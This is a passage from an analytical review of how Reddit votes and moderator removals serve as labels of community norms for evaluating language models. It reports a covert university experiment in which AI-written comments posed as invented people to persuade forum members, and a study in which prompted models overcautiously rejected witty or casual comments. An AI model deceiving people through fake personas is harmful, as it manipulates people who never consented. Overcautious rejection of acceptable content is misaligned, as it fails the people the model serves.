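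long-run average = μ − Cov(λ, r) / (1 − mean of λ)

Here μ is the mean of the private ratings. The covariance, Cov(λ, r), is positive if people with higher private ratings are more easily influenced, and negative if they are less easily influenced. If how easily people are influenced is unrelated to their private ratings, the covariance is zero and the effects of chance early ratings do not last.

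Suppose half the members of a forum privately rate a comment 1 and the other half rate it 0, so the true mean is 0.5. If λ is 0.2 for those who rate it 1 and 0.6 for those who rate it 0, the average settles at 0.67. In a second forum with the same mix of opinions, where λ is 0.4 for everyone, it settles at 0.5. A researcher would find a gap of 0.17 between the forums even though their members' opinions don't differ. The distortion can also differ between two comments in one forum and put them in the wrong order.

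Kontalexi and colleagues did not test this theory on data, and it concerns star ratings, which work somewhat differently from upvotes. But critics who defer to a high score, or say nothing when they see one, could distort upvotes in a similar way. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) proposes correcting votes for herding and page position together, because correcting for only one leaves the other bias in place.

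Simulated voters cannot yet replace such experiments. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), a language model simulating a series of readers upvoted a comment about library hours every time, whether the comment's initial score was raised, lowered or left alone. The same model had correctly predicted that an early upvote would attract more upvotes from people.

### When distortions cancel between two forums

Distortions in votes are most likely to cancel out between forums that have the same default sort order, similar numbers of voters and threads of similar length. Differences in taste can also distort the comparison. For example, if r/AskMen rewards jokes and r/AskWomen does not, the top comments about dating in r/AskMen may show what members find funny rather than what they think.

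Forums of different sizes can have different top comments even when their members hold the same opinions. In a hypothetical pair of forums, half the members of each support a policy, but supporters are keener and post the first comment in 70% of threads. In the larger forum, threads run to several hundred comments, and the first comment always stays on top because few readers scroll down. In the smaller one, threads have ten comments, and readers read them all before voting. The top comment will support the policy in 70% of threads in the larger forum and about 50% in the smaller one.

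A different default order could have the same effect, since so few people change the default. The subject may matter too. Muchnik and colleagues found herding on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, information technology, "fun" or general news. The distortion is therefore more likely to cancel out when comparing two political forums than when comparing a political forum with one about technology.

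It is unclear how much herding varies between subreddits. Glenski and Weninger found a significant effect of upvotes on posts in 22% of the 500 subreddits they compared. But their sample averaged fewer than 200 posts per subreddit, divided among three treatments, so the tests would have missed many real effects.

### Bought and coordinated votes

Some people vote to change the score rather than to express a preference. Marketers have a reason to plant favourable comments on Reddit because it is one of the sources that AI chatbots cite most often, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) puts the price of an upvote at two cents. At that price, 20 upvotes would cost 40 cents and could raise a comment from 40 points to 60, moving it ahead of one with 55. Reddit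 removes nearly two million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026), but outsiders cannot tell how many it misses.

Vote brigading, in which a group agrees to vote together, is a particular risk for comparisons between communities because researchers often choose rival forums. If members of one forum downvote the other's most characteristic comments, moderate comments will rise to the top and the two groups will look more alike than they are. The groups will look more different than they are if members organise to upvote their own side's most extreme comments.

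### Comments written by language models

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that they used dozens of accounts to test whether AI could change people's minds. The invented writers included a sexual assault survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment, and the moderators told the forum's members in April 2025. The university defended its approval of the study but warned the principal investigator, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit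 draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the bots posted more than 1,700 comments in a forum with 3.8 million members. That is probably too few to change a label for the whole forum. The comments could matter more to a researcher who studied the views of a small group, such as Black members, by collecting comments whose writers said they belonged to it.

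Estimates of how much of Reddit is AI-written differ widely, partly because they cover different kinds of text:

- **Before ChatGPT:** a detector flagged about 1.3% of Reddit texts between January and November 2022, according to *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024). This was below its rate of false alarms, so the true share was close to zero. It rose after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.
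- **2022 to 2024:** La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined nine million long comments from 51 subreddits. With a very strict threshold, the monthly share peaked at 6.3% in r/askscience and 1.3% in r/politics. A slightly looser threshold doubled the overall estimate.
- **2025:** the detection company Originality.ai gave a much higher figure in *15% of Reddit Posts are Likely AI-generated in 2025*.
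- **April to June 2026:** another detection company, Pangram, used texts of at least 50 words that volunteers had seen while browsing. PPC Land reports that it classified 11.6% of Reddit posts as AI-written but 98.1% of replies as human. Long texts were more often AI-written than short ones (13% against 3%), according to The Decoder.

The low figure for replies is reassuring for labels based on comments. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, similarly found that the share of AI-written posts rose by two to three percentage points more in 26 advice forums than in 90 hobby forums, but comments showed no such difference. Their method would miss an increase that was equal in both groups of forums.

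The risk also depends on when researchers collected their data. The comments that He and colleagues used are from 2019 to 2022, almost all from before ChatGPT's release. Chen and colleagues' data are all from 2024. Lin and Wei's data run from December 2020 to September 2025, so they cover the periods before and after the release, including the months of the Zurich experiment. Items from the same benchmark may therefore contain very different amounts of AI-written text.

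AI-written comments shift a label in proportion to their share of the text, as comments from outsiders do. The following examples assume that all AI-written comments express agreement. If human opinion is evenly divided and 2% of comments are AI-written, measured agreement rises only from 50% to 51%. If 10% are AI-written in one forum and none are in the other, two evenly divided communities appear to differ by five points. If 10% are AI-written in both forums, true figures of 70% and 30% become 73% and 37%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 36.

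The effect on vote labels could be larger if AI-written comments tend to get higher scores. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of comments that a detector flagged as AI-written with those of unflagged comments in 102 combinations of subreddit and month. The scores differed significantly in about a quarter of the combinations, and flagged comments scored higher in all but one of those. This is weak evidence that voters prefer AI-written comments, partly because the researchers did not match comments by topic or author. Some of the cases also come from r/teenagers, starting in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers attribute the early text there, which was repetitive and lacked punctuation, to older programs, but the detector may have mistaken teenagers' writing for a machine's.

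An AI-written comment is part of a forum's visible text, so it counts as evidence for claims about that text. It is not evidence of what a member thinks, although upvotes from real members are evidence that they liked it. GPT-4o may also be summarising text from ChatGPT when it writes labels, which gives other language models one more way to match a label without knowing the community.

Detectors make more mistakes about some groups than others, so deleting everything they flag could remove more real members from one community than from another. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an old OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of posts by Reddit users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by other users. Some of those posts may really have been AI-written, so the difference may not be due to false alarms. Ibrahim and Zaki compare changes in each group's average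 detector score, which cancels out any constant bias. Their method can estimate how much more AI-written text one group of forums has gained than another, but it cannot identify which comments to delete.

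## Tests of whether knowing the community improves predictions

Votes are noisy, and early votes influence later ones, but they may still contain information about what a particular community likes. Researchers can test this by training one model to predict approval from the text alone and another from the text plus the forum's name. If forums have distinct norms, the second model should predict better.

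### What an improvement would show

Suppose members of r/AskMen and r/AskWomen would rank a share d of all pairs of comments in opposite orders, and a share e of the vote labels are wrong. On the disputed pairs, a model that doesn't know the forum is right half the time, while a model that knows the forum and its preferences matches the label in 1 − e of cases. On all other pairs, the name makes no difference. The overall improvement is therefore:

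gain = d × (1/2 − e)

If the forums disagree about 20% of pairs and every label is right, knowing the forum's name raises prediction accuracy by 10 percentage points. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the gain is 4 points. If three quarters of the posts also reveal their forum, for example by opening with "Ladies", the name helps only with the rest, and the gain falls to 1 point. But the gain would also be 1 point if the forums disagreed about only 2% of pairs, every label were right and no post revealed its forum. A small gain is therefore weak evidence that two communities have similar norms.

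Knowing the community can improve predictions a lot for reasons other than a difference in values. From the community's name, a model can infer what subject the readers came for, how long a typical answer is and what the moderators forbid. A model that learns to favour long answers in r/AskHistorians has correctly learned what gets upvoted there, but the same readers may upvote one-line jokes elsewhere.

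### Predicting votes with and without the name

Kumar and colleagues ran this comparison on ComPRed, their dataset of more than a million pairs of comments. Its 187 subreddits cover five themes, and about half of the training pairs come from the gender and sexuality theme. As in the Stanford dataset, the preferred comment in each pair was posted later and has at least twice the other's score. The researchers kept only posts in which someone asks a question, and at most five pairs from each thread.

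They trained reward models from Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, with and without the subreddit's name before the question. The table shows how often each model picked the higher-scoring comment. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Theme | Subreddits | Without the name | With the name | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 63.3% | 64.5% | 1.2 |
| History | 5 | 64.1% | 65.2% | 1.1 |
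| Politics | 63 | 63.4% | 64.2% | 0.8 |
| Finance | 11 | 65.7% | 66.0% | 0.3 |
| Science | 71 | 66.1% | 66.2% | 0.1 |

Including the community's name improved predictions more for gender and politics than for finance and science, as one would expect if the name mattered most where values differ. But the gains are tiny, and the paper gives no margins of error. The history test has only 714 pairs, so a gain of 1.1 points means about eight more correct answers, which could easily be chance. In science, the name made a difference of about four pairs out of 4,263.

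Adding the community's name helped more on STEER-BENCH than on ComPRed, by roughly six to eight points for several of the stronger models, but STEER-BENCH's questions were meant to bring out differences between communities, while ComPRed contains whatever people asked. Most questions in a personal finance forum probably have the same good answer in a similar forum.

### Writing answers for the right forum

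Kumar and colleagues also trained Llama 2 to write answers. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred comment in each pair and less likely to produce the other. They trained one version with the subreddit's name and one without. Given pairs of answers, GPT-4 then predicted which would get more upvotes in the subreddit where the question appeared.

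The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the answer a model wrote when given the correct subreddit name. In the last column, the same model wrote the competing answer using the name of a random subreddit from the same theme.

| Theme | Against a model trained without names | Against the same model with a random name |
|---|---|---|
| History | 62.3% | 56.2% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Finance | 56.7% | 52.2% |
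| Science | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 54.0% |

These results look stronger than those of the reward models, but the comparison with the model trained without names is puzzling. The model with names won 55% to 62% of the direct comparisons, depending on the theme. Yet the two models did almost equally well against a simpler one that had only learned to imitate preferred comments. On finance questions, for example, the model with names beat it 57.0% of the time and the model without names 56.1%. If win rates followed the same rules as chess ratings, the model with names should have won only 51% to 52% of the direct comparisons in every theme. GPT-4's choices may depend on which two answers it compares, or some of the figures may be wrong.

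The random-name test avoids this problem because both answers come from one model. It shows that the model uses the name, but a random name can also lead the model to answer on the wrong topic. A question from r/flying might get an answer meant for r/dentistry, which would lose the comparison even if pilots and dentists had the same norms. The politics result is more interesting, although that theme also mixes countries and causes.

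One example more closely reflects a difference in outlook. Someone in r/Conservative asked for a news source that is right about 90% of the time. The model trained without forum names recommended CNN, the *New York Times* and the BBC, among others. The model trained with them suggested Reason, National Review, Bloomberg and Fox News. All three human judges preferred the second list.

Kumar and colleagues could not recruit enough members of each subreddit to judge the answers, so they hired Reddit users on Prolific who resembled the members, such as women for r/AskWomen and conservatives for r/Conservative. Only 13% used the subreddit daily, and 42% were new to it and spent five to ten minutes browsing it first. Three people compared the answers to each of 239 questions from eight subreddits. They chose the answer written with the subreddit's name 46.5% of the time and the other answer 37.1%,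 and called the rest ties.

The lead was largest in r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, though that figure comes from 29 questions. In the history forums, where the GPT-4 results had shown the greatest benefit, the human results were mixed. Part of the overall lead may also reflect better writing in general, since 14.2% of the answers written with the community's name were flagged as gibberish or repetitive by at least one judge, compared with 18.8% of those written without it.

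The judges agreed with one another only modestly (a kappa of 0.36), and their majority choice matched GPT-4's in 69.8% of cases. The judges and GPT-4 were both predicting what other people would upvote, so an answer that fits the popular image of r/Conservative could win even if the subreddit's members would have disliked it.

Kumar and colleagues suspected that the subreddit's name helps little when the question already reveals the subreddit. They trained a program to identify the subreddit from the question and compared its confidence with the results of the contests. The name did help less when the program was more confident, and the effect was statistically significant (p = 0.004) but small. They estimated that the win rate might be 57% when the program gave the right subreddit a 1% probability, and would still be about 54% when the question made the subreddit obvious. This redundancy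 therefore explains little of why the name's advantage was modest.

### One model for everyone or one for each community

Another way to look for local norms is to train a separate model for each community and compare it with a model trained on all the communities. Goyal and colleagues did this for VASTU, a set of 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits about games, science, advice, politics and general questions. The comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, so they contain almost no text from modern language models, but they may not reflect these communities today.

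VASTU labels a comment "high" if its score is above the 95th percentile for its subreddit, and "low" if it is below the 70th. An appendix instead describes the low group as the bottom 30%, a much stricter rule. VASTU leaves out the comments in between and samples equal numbers of high and low ones. Unlike ComPRed, it compares comments across threads and does not correct for when people posted them, so a comment can be "high" because it was an early reply to a very popular post.

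They measured success with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model rates a random high comment above a random low one. Suppose a model rates two high comments 0.9 and 0.4, and two low comments 0.6 and 0.2. It orders three of the four high-low pairs correctly, missing only 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

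The table compares models trained on all 15 communities with the average for models trained on a single community. Logistic regression and XGBoost use measured features of the text, such as politeness, readability and a numerical summary of its meaning. BERT and ModernBERT are language models that classify text instead of writing it.

| Model | One model for all communities | One model for each community |
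|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Separate models did better than the shared model in every row, even though each was trained on at most about 4,000 comments and the shared model on 60,000. Less data normally makes a model worse, so this is evidence of real local differences. However, the advantage for the best model is only 0.01, while results for individual communities vary by about 0.04 around their average.

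The pattern across models also suggests that the shared models partly inferred the community from the text. Logistic regression must give each feature the same weight everywhere, so politeness cannot count for a comment in one forum and against it in another. ModernBERT can recognise a comment about a game from its vocabulary and apply gamers' norms to it. The shared ModernBERT model may therefore have learned several sets of local norms, in which case the gap of 0.01 understates how much communities differ. Lin and Wei's test had already shown that models easily identify communities from text alone.

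Adding the subreddit's name and description raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.61 and that of four other language models by about 0.01. The true benefit may be a little larger, because the basic prompt may already have included the description. The paper says it did, but reports identical scores for that prompt and for a version that supposedly contained only the comment. For two small models that Goyal and colleagues had fine-tuned, seeing the comment being answered added another 0.05, far more than the community's name did. In any community, a reply such as "Exactly, twice a week" is hard to judge without knowing what it replies to.

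### Why prompted models did worse

Among models that were only prompted, GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.62, when given the community description and the preceding comment. Goyal and colleagues conclude that a model must be trained on a community's votes to recognise what the community values. They may be right, but the comparison puts prompted models at a disadvantage.

ModernBERT gave each comment a probability, but the prompted models answered only "high" or "low". With two possible answers, many pairs of comments tie, and AUROC counts each tie as half right. Suppose a model could rank comments as well as ModernBERT, with an AUROC of 0.74, but called only 20% of the high comments "high". Under standard assumptions about how its ratings are distributed, its "high" or "low" answers would score only 0.58, the same as GPT-4o with the basic prompt.

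The prompted models were cautious and, with the basic prompt, missed more than 80% of the highly upvoted comments. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to safety training that equates "desirable" with "sanitised". But the prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5% by upvotes, even though half of the test comments were, so a model that interpreted the question literally would be expected to answer no most of the time. Other prompts reduced the share of missed comments by almost 30 percentage points. The prompted models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, are also much less capable than current models.

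The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes, ten from each community. The model often rejected short, witty or casually profane comments as low-effort, and in-jokes on gaming forums as irrelevant. It also overrated answers that sounded authoritative but would not satisfy the experts in r/AskHistorians. The in-jokes and the historians' standards are specific to their communities, but users across much of Reddit like short, funny comments. Some of GPT-4o's mistakes therefore came from misjudging Reddit users in general, which a better description of each subreddit would not fix.

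Avoiding offence did not predict approval either. When Goyal and colleagues used an existing detector to rank comments from least to most toxic, the AUROC was 0.45, meaning the more toxic comment was the popular one in about 55% of pairs.

### Which communities benefit from their own model

Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Language of Approval*, studied 11 million posts, rather than comments, from 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. They trained models to separate posts in the top quarter of a subreddit's scores from posts in the bottom half. A single model for all communities had an AUROC of 0.654, while separate models for each community averaged 0.726.

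The researchers tested the single model on posts from all the subreddits at once and each separate model only on posts from its own, so that gap of 0.07 is not a fair measure of the benefit. For some communities, they also compared the two on the same posts. The separate models did better by 0.10 to 0.23 in the ten communities that gained most, which include r/pcmasterrace, r/nosleep and r/DnD. They did worse by 0.10 to 0.17 in the ten that lost most, such as r/PrequelMemes and r/selfie.

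The ten winners used more distinctive language than the ten losers, with an average distance from typical Reddit text of 0.39 compared with 0.26 (p = 0.03). This fits the idea that unusual communities have unusual standards, although the test leaves out the 80 communities in between. The losers mostly share memes and pictures, which a text-only model cannot process, so a small amount of local data may have helped little.

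Distinctive language need not mean distinctive values, however. The separate model for r/pcmasterrace, a forum about gaming computers, reached 0.92, which is remarkably high for predicting taste from text. The model may have learned to tell requests for technical help, which rarely get many upvotes, from posts that show off a new computer. Members may well prefer to see the latter on the front page, but that preference is little evidence of their opinions.

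The same study estimated which features of a post make a high score more likely, after accounting for the author's record, the time of posting and the subreddit. The odds of a high score were about 40% higher for each standard deviation of readability, and about 30% lower for posts full of questions. Toxicity reduced the odds by about 5%, the reverse of the pattern in VASTU. The difference may arise because this study used posts and VASTU used comments, or because VASTU's simple ranking did not account for other factors. These estimates are averages over 100 communities, so individual communities may differ.

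### Comparing related communities directly

Small gains in accuracy can hide differences that are clear when researchers look at one trait at a time. In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) looked at individual traits in 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance. Their method comes from the return potential model, a 1960s theory that describes a norm as a curve showing how much a group approves of each degree of a behaviour.

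They measured six traits: politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length. Their procedure had three steps:

1. A language model rewrote each comment in five versions that differed in one trait, for example from very toxic to very supportive.
2. A classifier estimated how much the trait had changed.
3. A model trained on the subreddit's votes predicted the score of the original and of each new version.

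If changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises the predicted score, the subreddit's members appear to like formality. Because the content stays the same, this comparison removes much of the effect of topic, which is an advantage over the tests above.

Park and colleagues conclude that even closely related communities have "remarkably diverse norms", but many of their curves have the same general shape, and the communities differed more in the strength of their preferences than in the direction. All the subreddits preferred supportive comments to toxic ones, though the preference was much stronger in r/askscience than in its parody, r/shittyaskscience. In the political forums, including r/republican and r/democrats, predicted approval barely changed between formal and neutral comments but fell steeply as comments became casual.

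Nobody voted on the rewritten comments, however, so a separate model for each subreddit predicted how they would score. Given two real comments and their posting times, these models picked the higher-scoring one about 74% of the time. Some differences between the curves may therefore come from differences in the models' errors. Annotators also judged only 71% of the rewritten comments suitable for the subreddit, compared with 91% of the originals.

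Another part of the study follows people who wrote in two related subreddits, so it doesn't rely on predicted votes. Users of r/wallstreetbets, known for crude jokes and reckless investments, were more formal, polite and supportive when they wrote in r/stocks. Style hardly changed among people who wrote in both r/askwomen and r/askmen, or in both r/republican and r/democrats.

The behaviour of r/wallstreetbets users shows that comparing communities can exaggerate how much their members differ. A researcher who compared r/wallstreetbets with r/stocks would find a clear difference in norms of conduct, even though some of the same people use both. The political result shows the opposite risk, since measures of style would miss most of the many things Republicans and Democrats disagree about.

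### What popular comments have in common

In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues looked for shared and local values in 16,000 highly upvoted comments. They took 100 comments from 2016 and 100 from 2022 from each of 80 subreddits, and asked GPT-4o for up to three qualities that might explain each comment's success. Two annotators checked a sample of 160 comments and found that 77% of the qualities it named were present.

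After merging similar words, the researchers sorted the qualities by how many subreddits they appeared in. In 2022, only humour and being relatable appeared in at least 60 of the 80. Another 20 qualities, such as empathy and accuracy, appeared in 20 to 60 subreddits, and 49 appeared in fewer. The counts suggest but do not establish that most values are local.

A single comment appears to be enough for a quality to count as present in a community. If so, rare qualities will look local even when all communities are identical. A quality found in 2% of popular comments everywhere would turn up in about 87% of samples of 100 comments, while one found in 0.2% would turn up in only 18%. The first would look nearly universal and the second would look confined to a few communities, even though each is equally common in every community.

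GPT-4o also knew the subreddit's name and that each comment had been popular, so it may have attributed qualities to the comments that fit the forum's reputation. Humour appeared in about 42% of the popular comments, but the researchers did not run the same analysis on low-scoring ones, so it is impossible to tell whether jokes do better than other comments or are simply common.

A separate test in the same study compared high-scoring comments with low-scoring ones, and it gives the clearest picture of what the subreddits share. The researchers measured prosociality, a combination of politeness, supportiveness and agreement, in up to 5,000 comments per subreddit and year. In 2016, prosociality had a statistically significant relationship with votes in 59 subreddits. More prosocial comments did worse in 45 of them and better in 14. In 2022, they did worse in 41 and better in nine.

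Most communities with a clear tendency leaned the same way, but about a fifth leaned the other way. Chance alone would produce only about two significant results in each direction among 80 subreddits, so the minority is real. A model that applied the majority's taste to these communities would get the direction of their preference wrong.

VASTU reports similar reversals, but its evidence is weaker. Prosocial language and words such as "I" and "my" raised a model's predictions on average in advice forums and lowered them in science forums. However, the method measures each effect relative to a typical comment. A feature that raised predictions equally in every forum could therefore average above zero where it is common and below zero where it is rare. The reversals may partly reflect how often people in each forum write about themselves. In the study of 80 subreddits, r/science was in fact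 one of the few places where prosocial comments did much better in 2016.

### How much of approval is shared

A rough way to divide approval into shared and local parts is to measure how much of a model's advantage over guessing remains without information about the community. On ComPRed, reward models that were not given community names kept 92% to 99% of it. On gender questions, for instance, they scored 13.3 points above chance, compared with 14.5 for the models with names. On VASTU, the shared ModernBERT model kept 96% and the shared logistic regression kept 79%.

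These figures are closer to an upper bound on the shared part than an estimate of it, because the models could often infer the community from the text. DialogRPT, an older model trained to predict scores across Reddit, provides a rough lower bound. Goyal and colleagues applied it to VASTU without further training, and it reached an AUROC of 0.59, or 38% of ModernBERT's advantage over guessing. The shared part therefore probably makes up between 38% and 96% of what models can predict on VASTU. The upper half of that range seems more likely, since a newer general model would presumably beat DialogRPT.

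Much of the variation in votes remains unpredictable, and some of it could reflect local norms that the models failed to learn. ModernBERT's AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.79 when the VASTU researchers compared low-scoring comments with the top 1% instead of the top 5%, so uncertain labels probably account for some of the errors. Votes also leave out norms that show up mainly in what moderators remove.

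An average over many subreddits is weak evidence about any particular pair. Two political forums may agree on nearly everything that makes a comment readable or funny but disagree on every question about gun control. If those questions are 2% of the total, knowing the forum's name will barely improve overall accuracy, but a benchmark of only those questions could measure a real difference.

Researchers could test this more directly by keeping the question and both answers fixed and changing only the forum's name. If replacing r/AskALiberal with r/AskConservatives reversed a reward model's ranking on gun control but not on how to write to a senator, the model would have learned a specific difference between the forums, which members of both could confirm or reject. Kumar and colleagues' reward models could be tested this way, but the paper reports only their accuracy, overall and in each subreddit.

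## Labels taken from moderation and community rules

Votes show which comments readers like, but a comment soon stops collecting votes after moderators remove it. To learn what a community forbids, researchers use moderation records, which show what moderators removed and sometimes which written rule they cited. A removal is an explicit judgement that a comment was unacceptable, so it comes closer to an injunctive norm than a count of how often an opinion appears in the text. But moderators make that judgement, and they are a tiny part of the membership.

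### Norms across Reddit and norms of single communities

Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, inferred norms from 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 subreddits between May 2016 and March 2017. They worked in five steps:

1. They saved public comments as they appeared and looked each one up again 24 hours later. Reddit replaces the text with "removed" if a moderator took the comment down and with "deleted" if the author did, so the researchers could identify the removals and find the original text in their own copy. They left out replies to removed comments, which moderators often delete along with them.
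2. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier to tell its removed comments from an equal number that had stayed up.
3. Each of the 100 classifiers then judged all 2.8 million removed comments, predicting whether its own subreddit would have removed them.
4. They grouped subreddits whose classifiers made similar predictions. This produced six groups, with three to 43 subreddits each, and four subreddits that fitted no group.
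5. To find norms shared across Reddit, they took the comments that at least 96 classifiers would remove. For each group or single subreddit, they took the 1% of comments that its classifiers flagged most often relative to all the others. Software sorted each set into ten topics, and three annotators read ten comments per topic and described the norm that these broke.

| Level | Norms found | Examples of what moderators removed |
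|---|---|---|
| Macro (almost all 100 subreddits) | 8 | Personal attacks, racist or homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs, pornographic links, criticism of moderators |
| Meso (a group of subreddits) | 21 | Jokes (r/science, r/AskHistorians and 20 others), personal anecdotes, comments that only say thanks, hostility to Muslims and immigrants |
| Micro (one subreddit) | 15 | High-school science theories in r/askscience, Wikipedia links as a source in r/AskReddit |

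Most of the macro norms are believable because 96 separately trained classifiers had to agree. Annotators described one odd norm as opposing views about Donald Trump, with the forbidden side depending on the subreddit. But a comment that almost every classifier flags cannot be one that half of Reddit would welcome. The paper's example insults Trump's supporters, so this norm may be another case of personal attacks.

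The meso and micro norms are less certain. On their own subreddits, the classifiers had an average F1 of 71%, a score that penalises both missed removals and false alarms (guessing would give about 50%). They were probably less accurate on comments from other subreddits, which they had to judge in step 3. Step 5 also yields about 28,000 comments for every group, whether or not the group has norms of its own. In a group of 43 subreddits that includes r/politics and r/aww, the supposed violations include talking about guns, hedging too much and disagreeing with other people's opinions. The moderators of r/politics are unlikely to enforce the last of these, because disagreement is so common there. The annotators could not identify any norm in 32 of the 100 topics they read.

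Chandrasekharan and colleagues also conclude that most of Reddit does not treat hostility to Muslims and immigrants as a violation, because a norm against it appeared in only one group, made up of three subreddits. But step 5 identifies what sets a group apart, so it can easily miss a norm that several groups enforce. The researchers also point out that a forum may strongly disapprove of spoilers but have no record of removing them if nobody posts them.

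Moderation removals reveal much more about how people may talk in a community than about what they believe or value. r/The_Donald and r/hillaryclinton supported opposing candidates in the 2016 election, but they are in the same group of 43 subreddits. r/atheism and r/Christianity are in different groups, but r/Christianity shares its group with r/spacex and r/AskHistorians, and most of that group has strict moderation in common.

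### Matching comments to written rules

The removal of a comment doesn't show why it was removed, so Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) used the replies in which moderators explain what a commenter did wrong. Their paper, *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, presents NormVio, a dataset of about 20,000 removed comments from 3,200 subreddits. For each comment, the moderator had cited a rule by its number or exact words. Park and colleagues sorted the rules into nine types and found that incivility and hate speech accounted for only 55% of the removals.

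On NormVio, giving a classifier the subreddit's name raised its F1 on incivility by eight points, whereas names added about one point or less to the accuracy of vote predictions on ComPRed. Some of the improvement on NormVio came from learning what each forum calls an offence. Adding the name corrected 154 false alarms for harassment, 106 of which were comments that moderators had removed as uncivil. r/classicwow, for example, has no rule against harassment, so its moderators cite the civility rule when one user calls another a "stupid idiot". A model can learn which rule moderators cite without learning whether r/classicwow tolerates insults more than other forums do.

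*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) keeps each community's own rules instead of merging them into types. The benchmark contains 13,371 comments that each broke one of 2,885 rules in 1,989 subreddits. It covers nine languages but is mostly in English. Each comment is paired with one from the same discussion that no moderator objected to. A model is given a comment, the subreddit's description and all the subreddit's rules, and chooses either the broken rule or "No rules broken". Some versions of the test also include the discussion, the original post and any images.

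To find out which rule each moderator meant, the researchers compared embeddings of about nine million archived comments by moderators with embeddings of 131,400 rules downloaded in November 2025. They counted a comment and a rule as a match if their similarity was above 0.79, but discarded the comment as ambiguous if two or more rules scored above 0.75. A language model then checked that the moderator was announcing a violation and not just discussing the rule. Three of the researchers read 100 of the comments, and their judgement agreed with the label in 96 cases.

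That is a good result, but it shows only that the labels reflect what moderators wrote. The comments date from 2005 to early 2023, so some of the 2025 rules may not have existed when the moderators intervened. PluRule is also not a random sample of removals. Only 16,289 of the 672,493 matched moderator comments led to a usable pair, mostly because text or user accounts had been deleted. The remaining violations are those whose text is still in the archive, presumably because it was copied in time or because the moderator only issued a warning. Kachwala and colleagues expect the benchmark to contain too many mild violations, since moderators often remove serious ones without comment.

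The best model they tested, GPT-5.2, chose correctly 57.7% of the time. The researchers describe this as barely better than the 50% that a program would get by always answering "No rules broken". That comparison is a little harsh, because such a program would never catch a violation, whereas GPT-5.2 named the exact rule for 43% of violations, compared with about 12% for a random choice among the options. False alarms are a bigger problem, since GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 28% of the acceptable comments. At these rates, if 50 of every 1,000 comments broke a rule, it would correctly identify about 22 violations and wrongly flag about 265 other comments. However, acceptable comments in ordinary threads may be easier to recognise than those in PluRule.

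GPT-5.2 did fairly well on rules about civility (69%), language (66%) and self-promotion (63%), but worse on rules about relevance (44%) and low effort (43%). Kachwala and colleagues conclude that models handle universal rules better than local ones. This fits the fact that rules about civility and self-promotion are the most widespread, but across all rule types, how common a rule is correlated only weakly with how well models apply it (0.11 to 0.40), and the correlation was significant for only one model size.

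Nobody has measured how well people do on this test, and some of the errors are debatable. In one example from r/santamonica, a commenter told another user "You must work for Dell" and called Dell a "right wing a-hole". The moderator cited a rule against calling people paid shills, but GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users. A different moderator might well have agreed with GPT-5.2.

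### Criteria that the written rules do not state

The scores may also be low because moderators apply unwritten criteria. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, searched for such criteria in the comments from the 2018 study. For each subreddit, they trained a model that splits a comment at random into two parts, scores each part, and combines the scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. Because the model learns to score fragments, it can also score a single phrase, so the researchers could compare a phrase's score across subreddits.

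In r/Games, the names of some games and companies predicted removal. When the researchers read the comments, they found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, which no one would expect from a general rule about civility or low quality. Place names such as "Utah" also predicted removal there, apparently because the moderators are unusually strict about staying on topic. In r/fantasyfootball, phrases such as "should I use" predicted removal. That forum has a written rule against threads about a user's own team, but users can't tell from the rule which questions moderators will count as breaking it.

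Written rules did not help ChatGPT much. Its average F1 was 0.70 when the prompt included only the subreddit's name and 0.68 when it also included the rules, while models trained on each subreddit's own removals averaged 0.81. In r/fantasyfootball, ChatGPT's score rose from 0.32 to 0.48 with the rules, but the trained model scored 0.82. The averages don't isolate the effect of the rules, because the question also changed from whether moderators would delete the comment to whether the rules prohibited it.

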